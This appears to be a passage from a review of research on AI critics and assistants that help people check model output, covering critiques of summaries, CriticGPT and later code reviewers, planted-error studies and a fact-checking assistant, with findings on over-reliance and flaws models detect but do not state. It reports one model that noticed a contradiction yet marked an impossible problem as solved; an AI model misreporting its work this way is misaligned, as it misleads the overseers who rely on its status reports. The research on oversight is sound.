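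Raters could check a critique against the passage, so approving it did not require trusting it. Saunders and colleagues tried to make checking easier by having the model add supporting quotations. The quotations saved raters a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Highlighting phrases that the critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

### Finding a flaw and reaching a verdict

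Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision about whether to accept something. Both raters of the misleading Azerbaijan summary gave it 5 out of 7, although only one had noticed the flaw involving the judges. In the misleading summary about Yafa, soldiers took her mother, when they had actually taken her father. The unassisted rater noticed this error and gave the summary 5. The assisted rater adopted the model's critique and marked the flaw as critical, but gave the summary a perfect 7.

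That last rating was probably a slip, and two examples can't establish a pattern. On average, the critiques lowered the ratings of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9. The experiment had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so nobody knows whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Reading eight critiques would probably lower most people's opinion of a good summary too.

The team had first tried a task much closer to judging. Raters compared summaries and picked the better one, and the team treated the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the right answer. Human-written critiques made a single rater significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance. Detecting an effect would have taken much more labelling, so the team dropped the comparisons and asked raters to list flaws instead, partly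 because they expected this to be the easiest task on which to measure a benefit.

Saunders and colleagues are open about this choice, which was sensible for a first experiment. But it means the 50% figure comes from the measure most likely to favour the critiques. The figure is not a 50% improvement in judgement, or even evidence of a clear improvement in overall verdicts.

The failed comparison test doesn't show that critiques are useless for verdicts either. Raters agreed with each other on only about 75% of comparisons, so a small effect would be hard to detect. The standard of correctness may also have understated the critiques' benefit. If a critique exposed a flaw that all five unassisted raters had missed and so led the assisted rater to choose the other summary, the test would count that choice as a mistake. But human critiques passed the same test, so the simplest explanation is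 that the model's critiques weren't good enough. This fits the team's finding that people judged them helpful considerably less often than human critiques.

Part of the difference must also come from the kind of flaw. Almost any summary leaves something out, so an objection about missing detail usually applies to both summaries and makes the list of flaws longer without affecting which summary is chosen.

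### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, one of the experiment's co-authors, called the 50% result "surprisingly strong" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. The model was no more capable than the raters, and the task was easy for people, so there was little room for help. On harder tasks, people will miss more flaws on their own, and a critic would have more to contribute. Leike also suggests that the raters may not have been very careful, or that fairly weak models may be good at noticing random flaws. If carelessness was the main reason, the critic was pointing out flaws the raters could have found themselves, which would be useful to tired reviewers but wouldn't help a careful expert much.

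Saunders and colleagues also make a theoretical argument for critiques, taken from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and check. Training a model by imitation requires someone who can do the task, while ordinary RLHF only requires people to recognise a good answer. With critiques, they only have to recognise a valid objection, and they can treat an answer as good if a capable critic cannot produce one. This would let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided.

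The argument holds only if every serious flaw has an objection that a person can recognise as valid. The paper acknowledges that this will sometimes be false. For example, a proposal for solving climate change may raise complex economic questions whose answers may require predictions about climate change, so objections to the proposal can be as hard to evaluate as the proposal itself.

The team calls the experiment a proof of concept, and it is a reasonable one for this programme. The model's descriptions helped people notice deliberate flaws more often, a result that could easily have failed to appear with models of this quality. The more ambitious hope is that critics will keep up with the models whose work they criticise.

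### Larger models

The team compared five models of different capability, each criticising its own summaries. Raters found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries and fewer than 70% of the best models'. The flaws in the better summaries were also harder to criticise, but the larger models still produced helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often. Their ability to criticise therefore improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise.

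That trend is the most encouraging in the paper, but it may not be general. The training data contained more critiques of the larger models' summaries, though the team thought this had little effect. The trend was less consistent on artificial problems such as addition and logic puzzles, and the team saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. They also didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, which would push the summaries towards whatever raters liked.

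The larger models, unlike the smallest ones, could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries. However, using a critique worked better than simply asking for a better summary only when the model first selected the best of several critiques. Producing several rewrites without critiques and choosing among them seemed to work at least as well.

### Producing, detecting and stating

A critic is useful only if it describes the flaws that it can detect. To test this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities by asking how good a summary each could deliver:

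1. **Producing.** The model writes one summary, and people judge its quality. This is the baseline.
2. **Detecting.** The model writes two summaries for the same question and estimates the probability that each has a flaw. The team keeps the one with the lower estimate, and people judge it.
3. **Stating.** The model again writes two summaries, then one critique of each. A person checks whether each critique is valid and how serious it is. The team keeps the summary with the less serious valid objection, and people judge it.

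All three procedures end with people judging a summary, so the results are on the same scale. One way to score them is to compare the summary that the team kept with the first of the pair. A perfect selector would score 75%. Half the time the first summary is already the better one, so the two are identical and count as half a win. The other half of the time the selector switches to a better summary and wins outright:

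½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75

A random choice would score 50%. If the model's critiques described every flaw behind its estimates, stating should do as well as detecting.

For summaries, both methods beat the baseline, but detecting flaws worked better than stating them, and the difference was about the same for small and large models. When people saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, their choices improved but still seemed worse than choices based on the model's own estimates.

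A second test used pairs of honest and misleading summaries, so the right choice was known in advance. The model picked the honest summary more reliably when it estimated flaws directly than when it rated its own critiques, however many critiques it wrote.

Among the artificial problems, detecting was also ahead on logic puzzles, where a critique had to name a condition that the answer failed to satisfy, but stating was ahead on addition problems and multiple-choice reading comprehension. Stating's lead on those two tasks is probably an effect of the method. Stating includes an outside check on whether the critique is right, so the model can guess at a flaw and have wrong guesses thrown out, whereas detecting has no such check.

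The difference for summaries may not consist entirely of specific flaws that the model failed to mention. For example, the model might detect the writing style of a contractor whose summaries often had flaws. Its estimate would then be useful, but it would have no particular flaw to describe.

### Why an unstated flaw matters to the judge

Someone who sees only the critique doesn't benefit from flaws the model detected but didn't describe. Suppose a model puts the probability of a flaw in the Azerbaijan summary at 90%, but its critique mentions only a missing duty. The evaluator confirms that the duty is missing, considers it minor and accepts the summary, which still wrongly includes the judges. The critique may have made things worse, because an evaluator who sees only trivial objections may assume that a thorough search found nothing serious.

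Showing the judge the 90% would help a little, but the judge would have to take it on trust, like an outcome forecast.

The estimates can also repeat people's mistakes, because the model is trained on people's labels. If everyone overlooks a certain kind of security hole in software, the model learns to call such code sound. A critic trained to write objections that people find valid could still point out the hole, because people might recognise it once it is described. Saunders and colleagues therefore want to improve critiques even where direct estimates currently look better.

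OpenAI called reducing the gap an important priority, but Leike, a member of the team, wrote about six months later that he considered it surprisingly small. He reported that the team had since struggled to reproduce the problem cleanly in toy tasks or on a set of code made for the purpose. He was still concerned, though, that the gap didn't shrink in larger models.

Later studies have found related weaknesses in newer models. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 language models on problems with faulty premises. Some models detected flaws without articulating them, and most depended heavily on an explicit instruction to look for errors. Anyone using a model as a critic can easily include that instruction.

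In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems given to small open models. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could distinguish the corrupted problems from the clean ones almost perfectly. The models' expressed confidence was of almost no use, because it took one of two extreme values and the error rate was about the same at both. However, the classifier couldn't predict which final answers would be wrong either, so reading a model's internal activity would not tell a judge whether its answer was right.

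Current models sometimes point out a flaw and then ignore it. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), several models received a problem about a beam on a supporting bed, with a gauge reading that contradicted the rest of the description. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 both pointed out the contradiction. Astra reported that it could not solve the problem, but Fable gave a solution anyway and marked the problem as solved. A judge who checked only the status would have accepted Fable's answer, even though the full reply described the flaw. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

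## Critiques of code: CriticGPT and its successors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues, describes OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained with RLHF to point out mistakes in code. It learned from people's ratings of its critiques, whereas the 2022 critic learned by imitating contractors. CriticGPT is long out of date, but the paper is still useful because it compares a critic, people, and people working with the critic on the same task, which few studies do.

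The code came from real requests to ChatGPT, mostly for short Python programs. Bugs in code are less a matter of opinion than flaws in a summary, so it is easier to tell whether a critique of code is right.

### Training on planted bugs

The obvious way to train a critic is to collect critiques of ordinary answers and ask people which are best. But many answers have no serious flaw, and people can't easily tell whether an obscure objection is right or whether a critique has missed something important. So the team had contractors plant the flaws:

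1. **Plant a bug.** A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle bug, then describes it as if they had found it in a code review. They also run an existing critic on the code, and the bug should escape it in at least one of three attempts.
2. **Compare critiques.** The same contractor rates four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description. They mark whether each critique mentions the planted bug, misses anything serious, includes a nitpick or invents a problem, and how good it is overall.
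3. **Train a reward model.** This model learns to predict the overall ratings, so that it can score new critiques without a person.
4. **Optimise the critic.** Reinforcement learning pushes the critic towards critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. **Search.** For each new program, the critic drafts many critiques and the system picks one.

Planting the bug gives the contractor something definite to look for in a critique. Raters agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse, though only GPT-4 graded that comparison.

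A critic trained on planted bugs learns to find the kinds of bugs that people plant. Before the search step was added, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error rare among the planted bugs. Training a critic of plans this way would have the same problem, probably in a worse form. A contractor could easily delete a step from the clinic's plan, but could hardly plant an import tool that fails to read the old files, because that flaw isn't in the plan's text.

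### The file-path example

One user asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code worked out the file's full path and checked whether it started with "/safedir", which seems to be exactly what the user asked for.

According to CriticGPT's critique, an attacker could get around the check with a similarly named folder or a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. The folder method takes seconds to confirm. A file in "/safedir_private" passes the check because its path also starts with "/safedir".

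The critique recommended comparing the two paths with the function *commonpath* or using a more robust method. *Commonpath* solves the problem of similar names, but it compares only the text of the paths, so a symbolic link inside the folder would still pass the check. A judge could therefore confirm the objection, adopt the suggested repair and still have an insecure program. The critique also listed opening files only for reading as a problem, although the request hadn't mentioned writing. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other issues.

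### Thoroughness against false alarms

A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The search step, which the team calls Force Sampling Beam Search, lets developers choose the balance. It forces the critic to start a comment by quoting some of the code, generates four versions and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another comment onto each of those. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

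reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

The first term rewards critiques that would probably appeal to raters, who were told to favour accuracy and avoid nitpicks. The second adds a fixed bonus, the modifier, for each passage the critique comments on. In an invented example, a critique with two comments scores 2.0 on the first term and one with four comments scores 1.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.8, so the shorter critique wins, but raising the modifier to 0.4 makes them 2.8 and 3.0, so the longer one wins.

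Developers can change the modifier without retraining the critic. The team tried settings that averaged two to five comments, and used an average of about four for most results. They didn't know which setting would help human raters most, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

### What people, the critic and the team found

The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The natural bugs were mistakes by ChatGPT that an earlier rater had caught.

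| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | People with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to a critique by people alone, natural bugs | – | 63% | 60% |
| Preferred to a critique by people alone, planted bugs | – | Over 80% | – |
| Bugs caught | Fewest | Many more | About the same as CriticGPT |
| Invented bugs and nitpicks | Fewest | Most | In between |

In OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment, contractors preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to those written without it 60% of the time. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that people with this help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", which can easily be misread as how often they found more bugs.

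CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors, but so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. CriticGPT's special training explains only part of its advantage over people. The researchers think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot. They also expect that some people could beat the models.

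People wrote much more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT than without it, but these were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. People mostly contributed by filtering the model's output. The combined critiques had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the model's, and they balanced thoroughness and accuracy better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of its search. They still had more false claims than critiques by people alone, so people failed to remove some of the model's mistakes.

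How the contractors worked helps explain this. Each started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often left a comment unchanged or deleted it, but less often reworded one or added their own. Assisted raters in the 2022 experiment behaved similarly. The filled-in form may have caused some of this behavior, but in the CriticGPT experiment no group wrote its own comments before seeing the model's.

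OpenAI also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic raised a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The difference is encouraging, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group and people who have just read an objection may be inclined to accept it.

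### Picking the program that works

An experiment in the paper's appendix directly tested whether critiques improve decisions. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the working one without running either. Giving them a critique of each solution made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly.

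McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak for these problems. They had generated many solutions to get problems this hard, but they generated only one critique per solution, using an early critic without the search step. Their explanation is reasonable, and current critics are far more capable, but the 2022 team also failed to show a benefit when people chose between summaries.

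In the 2022 work on summaries, models were better at detecting flaws than at stating them. The paper reports a different pattern for code. The team trained separate models to recognise code with a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still described the bug about 54% of the time.

### The reviewer that OpenAI put into use

OpenAI now uses a much stronger successor to CriticGPT on its own software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe this reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They trained it as part of OpenAI's Codex coding models, and it comments on pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit for review before merging them into a shared codebase. They consider CriticGPT unsuitable for this work because it was designed for simpler tasks.

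CriticGPT had access to only a short piece of code, while the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. In OpenAI's tests, the wider access helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. The equivalent for the clinic would be a critic that could try the import tool as well as read the plan.

The team deliberately gave up some thoroughness to reduce false alarms, because they expected programmers to ignore a noisy tool. They want each comment to have a high value of

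P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves an average of 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes, while one with a 20% chance wastes an average of 14. The break-even point is 37.5%, but it drops to about 0.5% if catching the flaw would save 100 hours. A reviewer that comments only when it is fairly confident may therefore suit routine software but not a clinic's patient records, where more comments would be better as long as people keep reading them. OpenAI lets programmers adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms for each project, and it prefers more sensitive checks when training models.

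Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments, and over 80% of reactions were positive. These figures suggest the comments are useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Similar figures vary widely between settings. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved, whereas *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that programmers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'.

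Checking a comment can also be harder than the usual argument for critiques assumes. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after an hour of investigation that it was right.

Trębacz also reported that people were starting to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how many bugs get past the reviewer and didn't consider this reliance a major problem at the time. The reviewer and the code generator use the same underlying model, so they may well miss the same bugs.

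### Do people keep looking?

People and AI reviewers tend to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT made only 10% of the comments that human reviewers made on the same code changes, while about 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful problems. A person and a model together should therefore find more than either alone, as long as the person keeps looking for problems.

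Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, nearly all professionals. The researchers planted 48 flaws, ranging from logic errors to misleading documentation, in small programs. Developers reviewed some programs unaided and others starting from a review by ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. In a third condition, they started from a "perfect" review that listed exactly the planted flaws, and the researchers told them an AI had written it.

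| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews made people's reports longer, but the additional issues were mostly minor. The reviews included 42% of the planted flaws on average, and developers working alone found half of the flaws. If developers given a review had also found half of the flaws it missed, they would have reported about 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50), but they reported 50%. This calculation is rough, partly because flaws that are hard for a model to find may also be hard for people, but it suggests that the developers largely stopped searching. They also concentrated on the lines that the AI review had mentioned. With only 24 reviews in each condition,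 the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

Even the perfect review saved no time, apparently because people still had to understand and check every comment. Its comments were all correct, so this condition didn't test how well people reject false ones.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after reviewers have submitted their own. That would probably help them search for problems independently, but it may be unpopular. In a field experiment at a Swedish company, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred seeing the AI's review first to asking for help as they went, although this depended on how well they knew the code.

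### How much a clean review is worth

AI code reviewers have improved a lot since GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that had introduced real bugs, which people had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of 1,000 open-source cases, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. The newer reviewer also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after merging the change, so it could have added to the original human review.

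Results were up to 25.5% lower on a company's private code, partly because finding more of those bugs required knowledge of the project that wasn't in the change itself. Evaluating a plan usually requires that kind of knowledge too. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. Two of the three work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI to review every code change, so they had little commercial reason to make AI reviewers look bad. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework, at three levels of effort. All the changes had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard.

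The best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong changes, compared with 67% at low effort. Across all settings, the reviewers accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%).

By the researchers' count, about 17% of Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If such a reviewer catches 55% of the wrong changes and mistakenly flags about 9% of the correct ones, a rough calculation suggests that around 9% of the changes it approves would still be wrong. Roughly halving the risk is worth the small cost of a review, but it doesn't justify skipping human judgement. Some organisations may skip it anyway. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a company where AI review largely replaced human review after staff were ordered to double their output with AI.

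The true catch rate may be higher than 55%, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have checked for something the original request didn't require. Critics of plans have the same problem when the goal is vague.

### One hundred planted errors

A scientific paper is more like a plan than code is, in that a reviewer can't run it to see whether it works. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting important information. The first set was too easy for current models, so Litvak made the errors subtler.

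The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. All 11 systems together caught 93. Repeated runs of the same model found no additional errors, so the improvement came from combining different systems. Litvak cites a similar experiment across eight research fields in which the best configuration found 71.6% of the errors.

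All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the study's design made in advance) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them, so a careful reviewer should ask about this. That the clinic has no way back to the old system is also an omission, and pooling critics might not reveal it.

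The experiment didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about seven for each planted error it caught. Many of the others may have been right, since the original papers had flaws too, but nobody checked. The 11 systems together made about 3,600 comments, or 360 per paper before removing duplicates. A human judge would not read such a long list carefully, so 93 is an upper limit on the errors that pooled critiques could bring to a person's attention, and the person would probably notice far fewer. Litvak used a language model to match comments with errors and checked only some of the matches by hand.

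### Naming the right flaw

A critic can correctly reject a piece of work but misidentify the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduces five datasets to test for this in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. Experts checked the solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, marked or described the error. A model must first decide whether a solution is flawed, then identify the same error as the expert.

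Some models were much better at recognising that a solution was flawed than at identifying the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger models at the first task but significantly worse at the second. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is out of date. The two abilities are still worth measuring separately, because a judge who acts on a mistaken critique may change a sound part of the plan and leave the real flaw in place.

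The results on medical questions show why experts might want a critic. Clinicians assessed GPT-4's written answers to exam questions, most of which the researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong. The clinicians could look things up and took a median of 29 minutes per question. Individual clinicians accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones, and almost every model did better than they did. However, the standard of correctness was uncertain, because on 97 of the 319 questions neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. The researchers left those questions out of the results.

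In the hardest task, arguments about whether a program worked reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Programming experts identified the reference error only 26% of the time, and the models also did badly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when an argument's conclusion is wrong. Someone judging a plan doesn't have that clue, because nobody knows yet whether the plan will work.

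## Evidence without a verdict: Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant

An assistant can collect evidence and leave the conclusion to the judge, whereas a critique supplies a conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine versions of a fact-checking assistant, ranging from a bare list of search results to a complete argument with a verdict. These Google DeepMind experiments are probably the closest test of claim decomposition as an aid, although people checked single sentences rather than plans.

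The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers decided whether each sentence was accurate, and the team treated the majority's decision as the right answer.

### How the assistant checks a sentence

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now well out of date. The team trained it on examples of fact-checks by people, and it followed the same five steps as they did:

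1. **Split.** The model lists the separate factual claims in the sentence.
2. **Search.** It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim, and continues until it has enough to judge them all.
3. **Quote.** It selects the most relevant passages, and software checks that each one appears word for word in the search results.
4. **Reason.** It explains whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations.
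5. **Rate.** It rates the sentence as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

In the paper's sample output, the model identified two claims about strawberries, that they contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day. For the second claim, it reasoned that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. However, one of its quotations gave the usual content of fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams, and the bottom of that range is only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict may well be right, but only someone who read the quotations would know that the sources disagreed.

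To measure the AI's confidence, the team ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 runs per sentence on average. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence as accurate, the confidence was 61%. This measures how consistent the model is, so a model that made the same mistake every time would appear certain. On these sentences, though, answers with higher confidence were more often correct.

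### Which cases go to people

The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters, whom the team hired online and who could search the web themselves. Combining several raters' answers by majority vote helped (80.6% in one analysis and 84.7% in another), but the AI was still ahead. People did better only where the AI's confidence was low, so the team combined the two with a simple rule:

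- If confidence is above 0.62, use the AI's verdict.
- If confidence is 0.62 or lower, use the people's verdict.

A sentence went to people if 20 or fewer of the 33 runs agreed on it, and otherwise stayed with the AI. The AI judged 60.5% of the 280 sentences selected by this rule correctly and people judged 71.3% correctly, so handing them over raised the combined accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%.

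The gain is modest because people decided only 15% of the cases. The figures imply that the AI made roughly 236 mistakes, about 111 of them on the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were on sentences where the AI was confident, so under this rule nobody would have looked at them. Even flawless raters could therefore have raised the combined accuracy only to about 93.5%.

The team also chose the threshold using the same sentences on which it measured the result, which probably makes the rule look a little better than it is. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on separate data and tried this kind of routing with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on tasks that included science questions, long documents and detecting deception. The combination of people and AI scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong,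 so it was little help in choosing which cases people should decide. People also had less to add, since they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items.

### What raters saw and what they got right

The team then divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others each saw a different selection from the assistant's output. All assisted groups read warnings that the assistant could be wrong. The table shows how individual raters did on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

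| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong (catch rate) | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower | No clear change |
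| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | Lower | No clear change |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. It means a rater with no help would catch about 68 of the AI's 111 mistakes, while one who saw the full argument would catch about 50. This is over-reliance, even though raters who saw the full argument scored slightly higher overall than those with no help.

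Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. But they raised the share of the AI's mistakes that people caught by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. About five of the six points of overall improvement came from sentences the AI got right. So the quotations helped people reach correct conclusions that the AI had also reached, without leading them to repeat its mistakes. That is valuable, but an organisation that wants a person to catch what the AI misses would gain very little.

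One likely reason is that the AI chose the evidence. If its searches missed the page that would have settled the question, its verdict was probably wrong and its quotations were probably not much use. Even when the verdict is hidden, the person still relies on the AI's judgement of what is worth reading.

The experiment is less conclusive about claim decomposition itself. The model split the sentence into claims to guide its own search, and the list of claims appeared only in its reasoning. The most successful version of the assistant showed raters only search results and quotations, so they never saw the list. No group saw the list without the AI's opinion of the claims. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment that showed people the steps of a decomposition, but it also showed them the AI's intermediate answers. It is therefore still unknown whether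 a person checks better with only a list of claims.

The advantage of quotations over no help could also be due to chance. If none of the nine forms of help had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, at least one form would still differ from the unaided group as much as quotations did about 19% of the time. Quotations did significantly better than the opposing arguments and than a verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other forms. The harm from the full argument is much harder to attribute to chance.

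### Passages and explanations in other experiments

Other teams have found much the same difference between evidence and explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people check claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to be hard to verify. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages, while others saw an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

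| | No help | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Minutes per claim with each aid | – | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The passages and the explanation worked about equally well overall, and people took less than half as long with the explanation, but they did worse than guessing when it was wrong. With both, people took 2.7 minutes per claim and were right 43% of the time when the AI was wrong, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone.

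Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both sides. This raised accuracy to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the ordinary explanation was right. In DeepMind's experiment, opposing arguments likewise avoided over-reliance but did not make people more accurate. This may be partly because the raters were given twice as much text as any other group and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

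The missing-evidence problem also affected this experiment. The ten passages contained everything needed to check about 82% of the claims. The AI's explanations were right for 80% of those claims and 68% of the rest, and people were less accurate on the rest too.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to fact-check answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as people who had the whole article, and they were faster. People who saw an AI explanation were also fast, but they accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more of its errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so the explanations were particularly one-sided. For complicated answers, there were signs that people did better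 with the whole article, presumably because three paragraphs can leave out context that matters. The same may be true of plans, which are at least as complicated as anything in the study.

Evidence can help only if people read it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on each of several claims, with two source documents they could open. Participants named the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used them less when they also had a written explanation. That would help explain why adding quotations to a full argument doesn't protect people from being misled by it. People can feel they have already dealt with the evidence once they have read a summary of it.

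### Pay and practice

Perhaps people would check more carefully if they had more at stake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to over-rely on AI by weighing the effort of checking against what a correct answer is worth to them. In five experiments with 731 people solving mazes, over-reliance fell when explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer paid more.

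Jain and colleagues also offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. Among raters with no help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%. With the same bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters. This may be compatible with the maze result, because checking an explanation of a maze can take much less effort than solving the maze, but checking the assistant's reasoning means reading the sources, which is most of the work of fact-checking.

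Practice had a larger effect than pay. In a follow-up experiment, 264 people used the search results and quotations, and the team took a majority vote for each sentence. The majority was right about 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which brought the combined accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%. That is the best result in the paper and two points above the 89.3% from routing without assistance. However, some of the improvement may have come from experience and not from the quotations, because the 89.3% used raters from the first round, while the follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before.

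A third round compared assisted and unassisted raters at the same time, after many of them had become more experienced. Individual unassisted raters now got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. On the low-confidence sentences they got 74.1% right, slightly more than the earlier raters got with quotations.

| Method, third round | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing to unaided raters | 90.3% |
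| Routing to raters with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Routing to raters with the full argument | 89.3% |
| Routing to raters with the full argument and confidence | 88.9% |

The quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full argument with the confidence score significantly reduced individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Without the score, the full argument reduced accuracy slightly, but not significantly. Almost all the remaining gain over the AI alone came from sending the right cases to experienced people and letting them judge those cases unaided.

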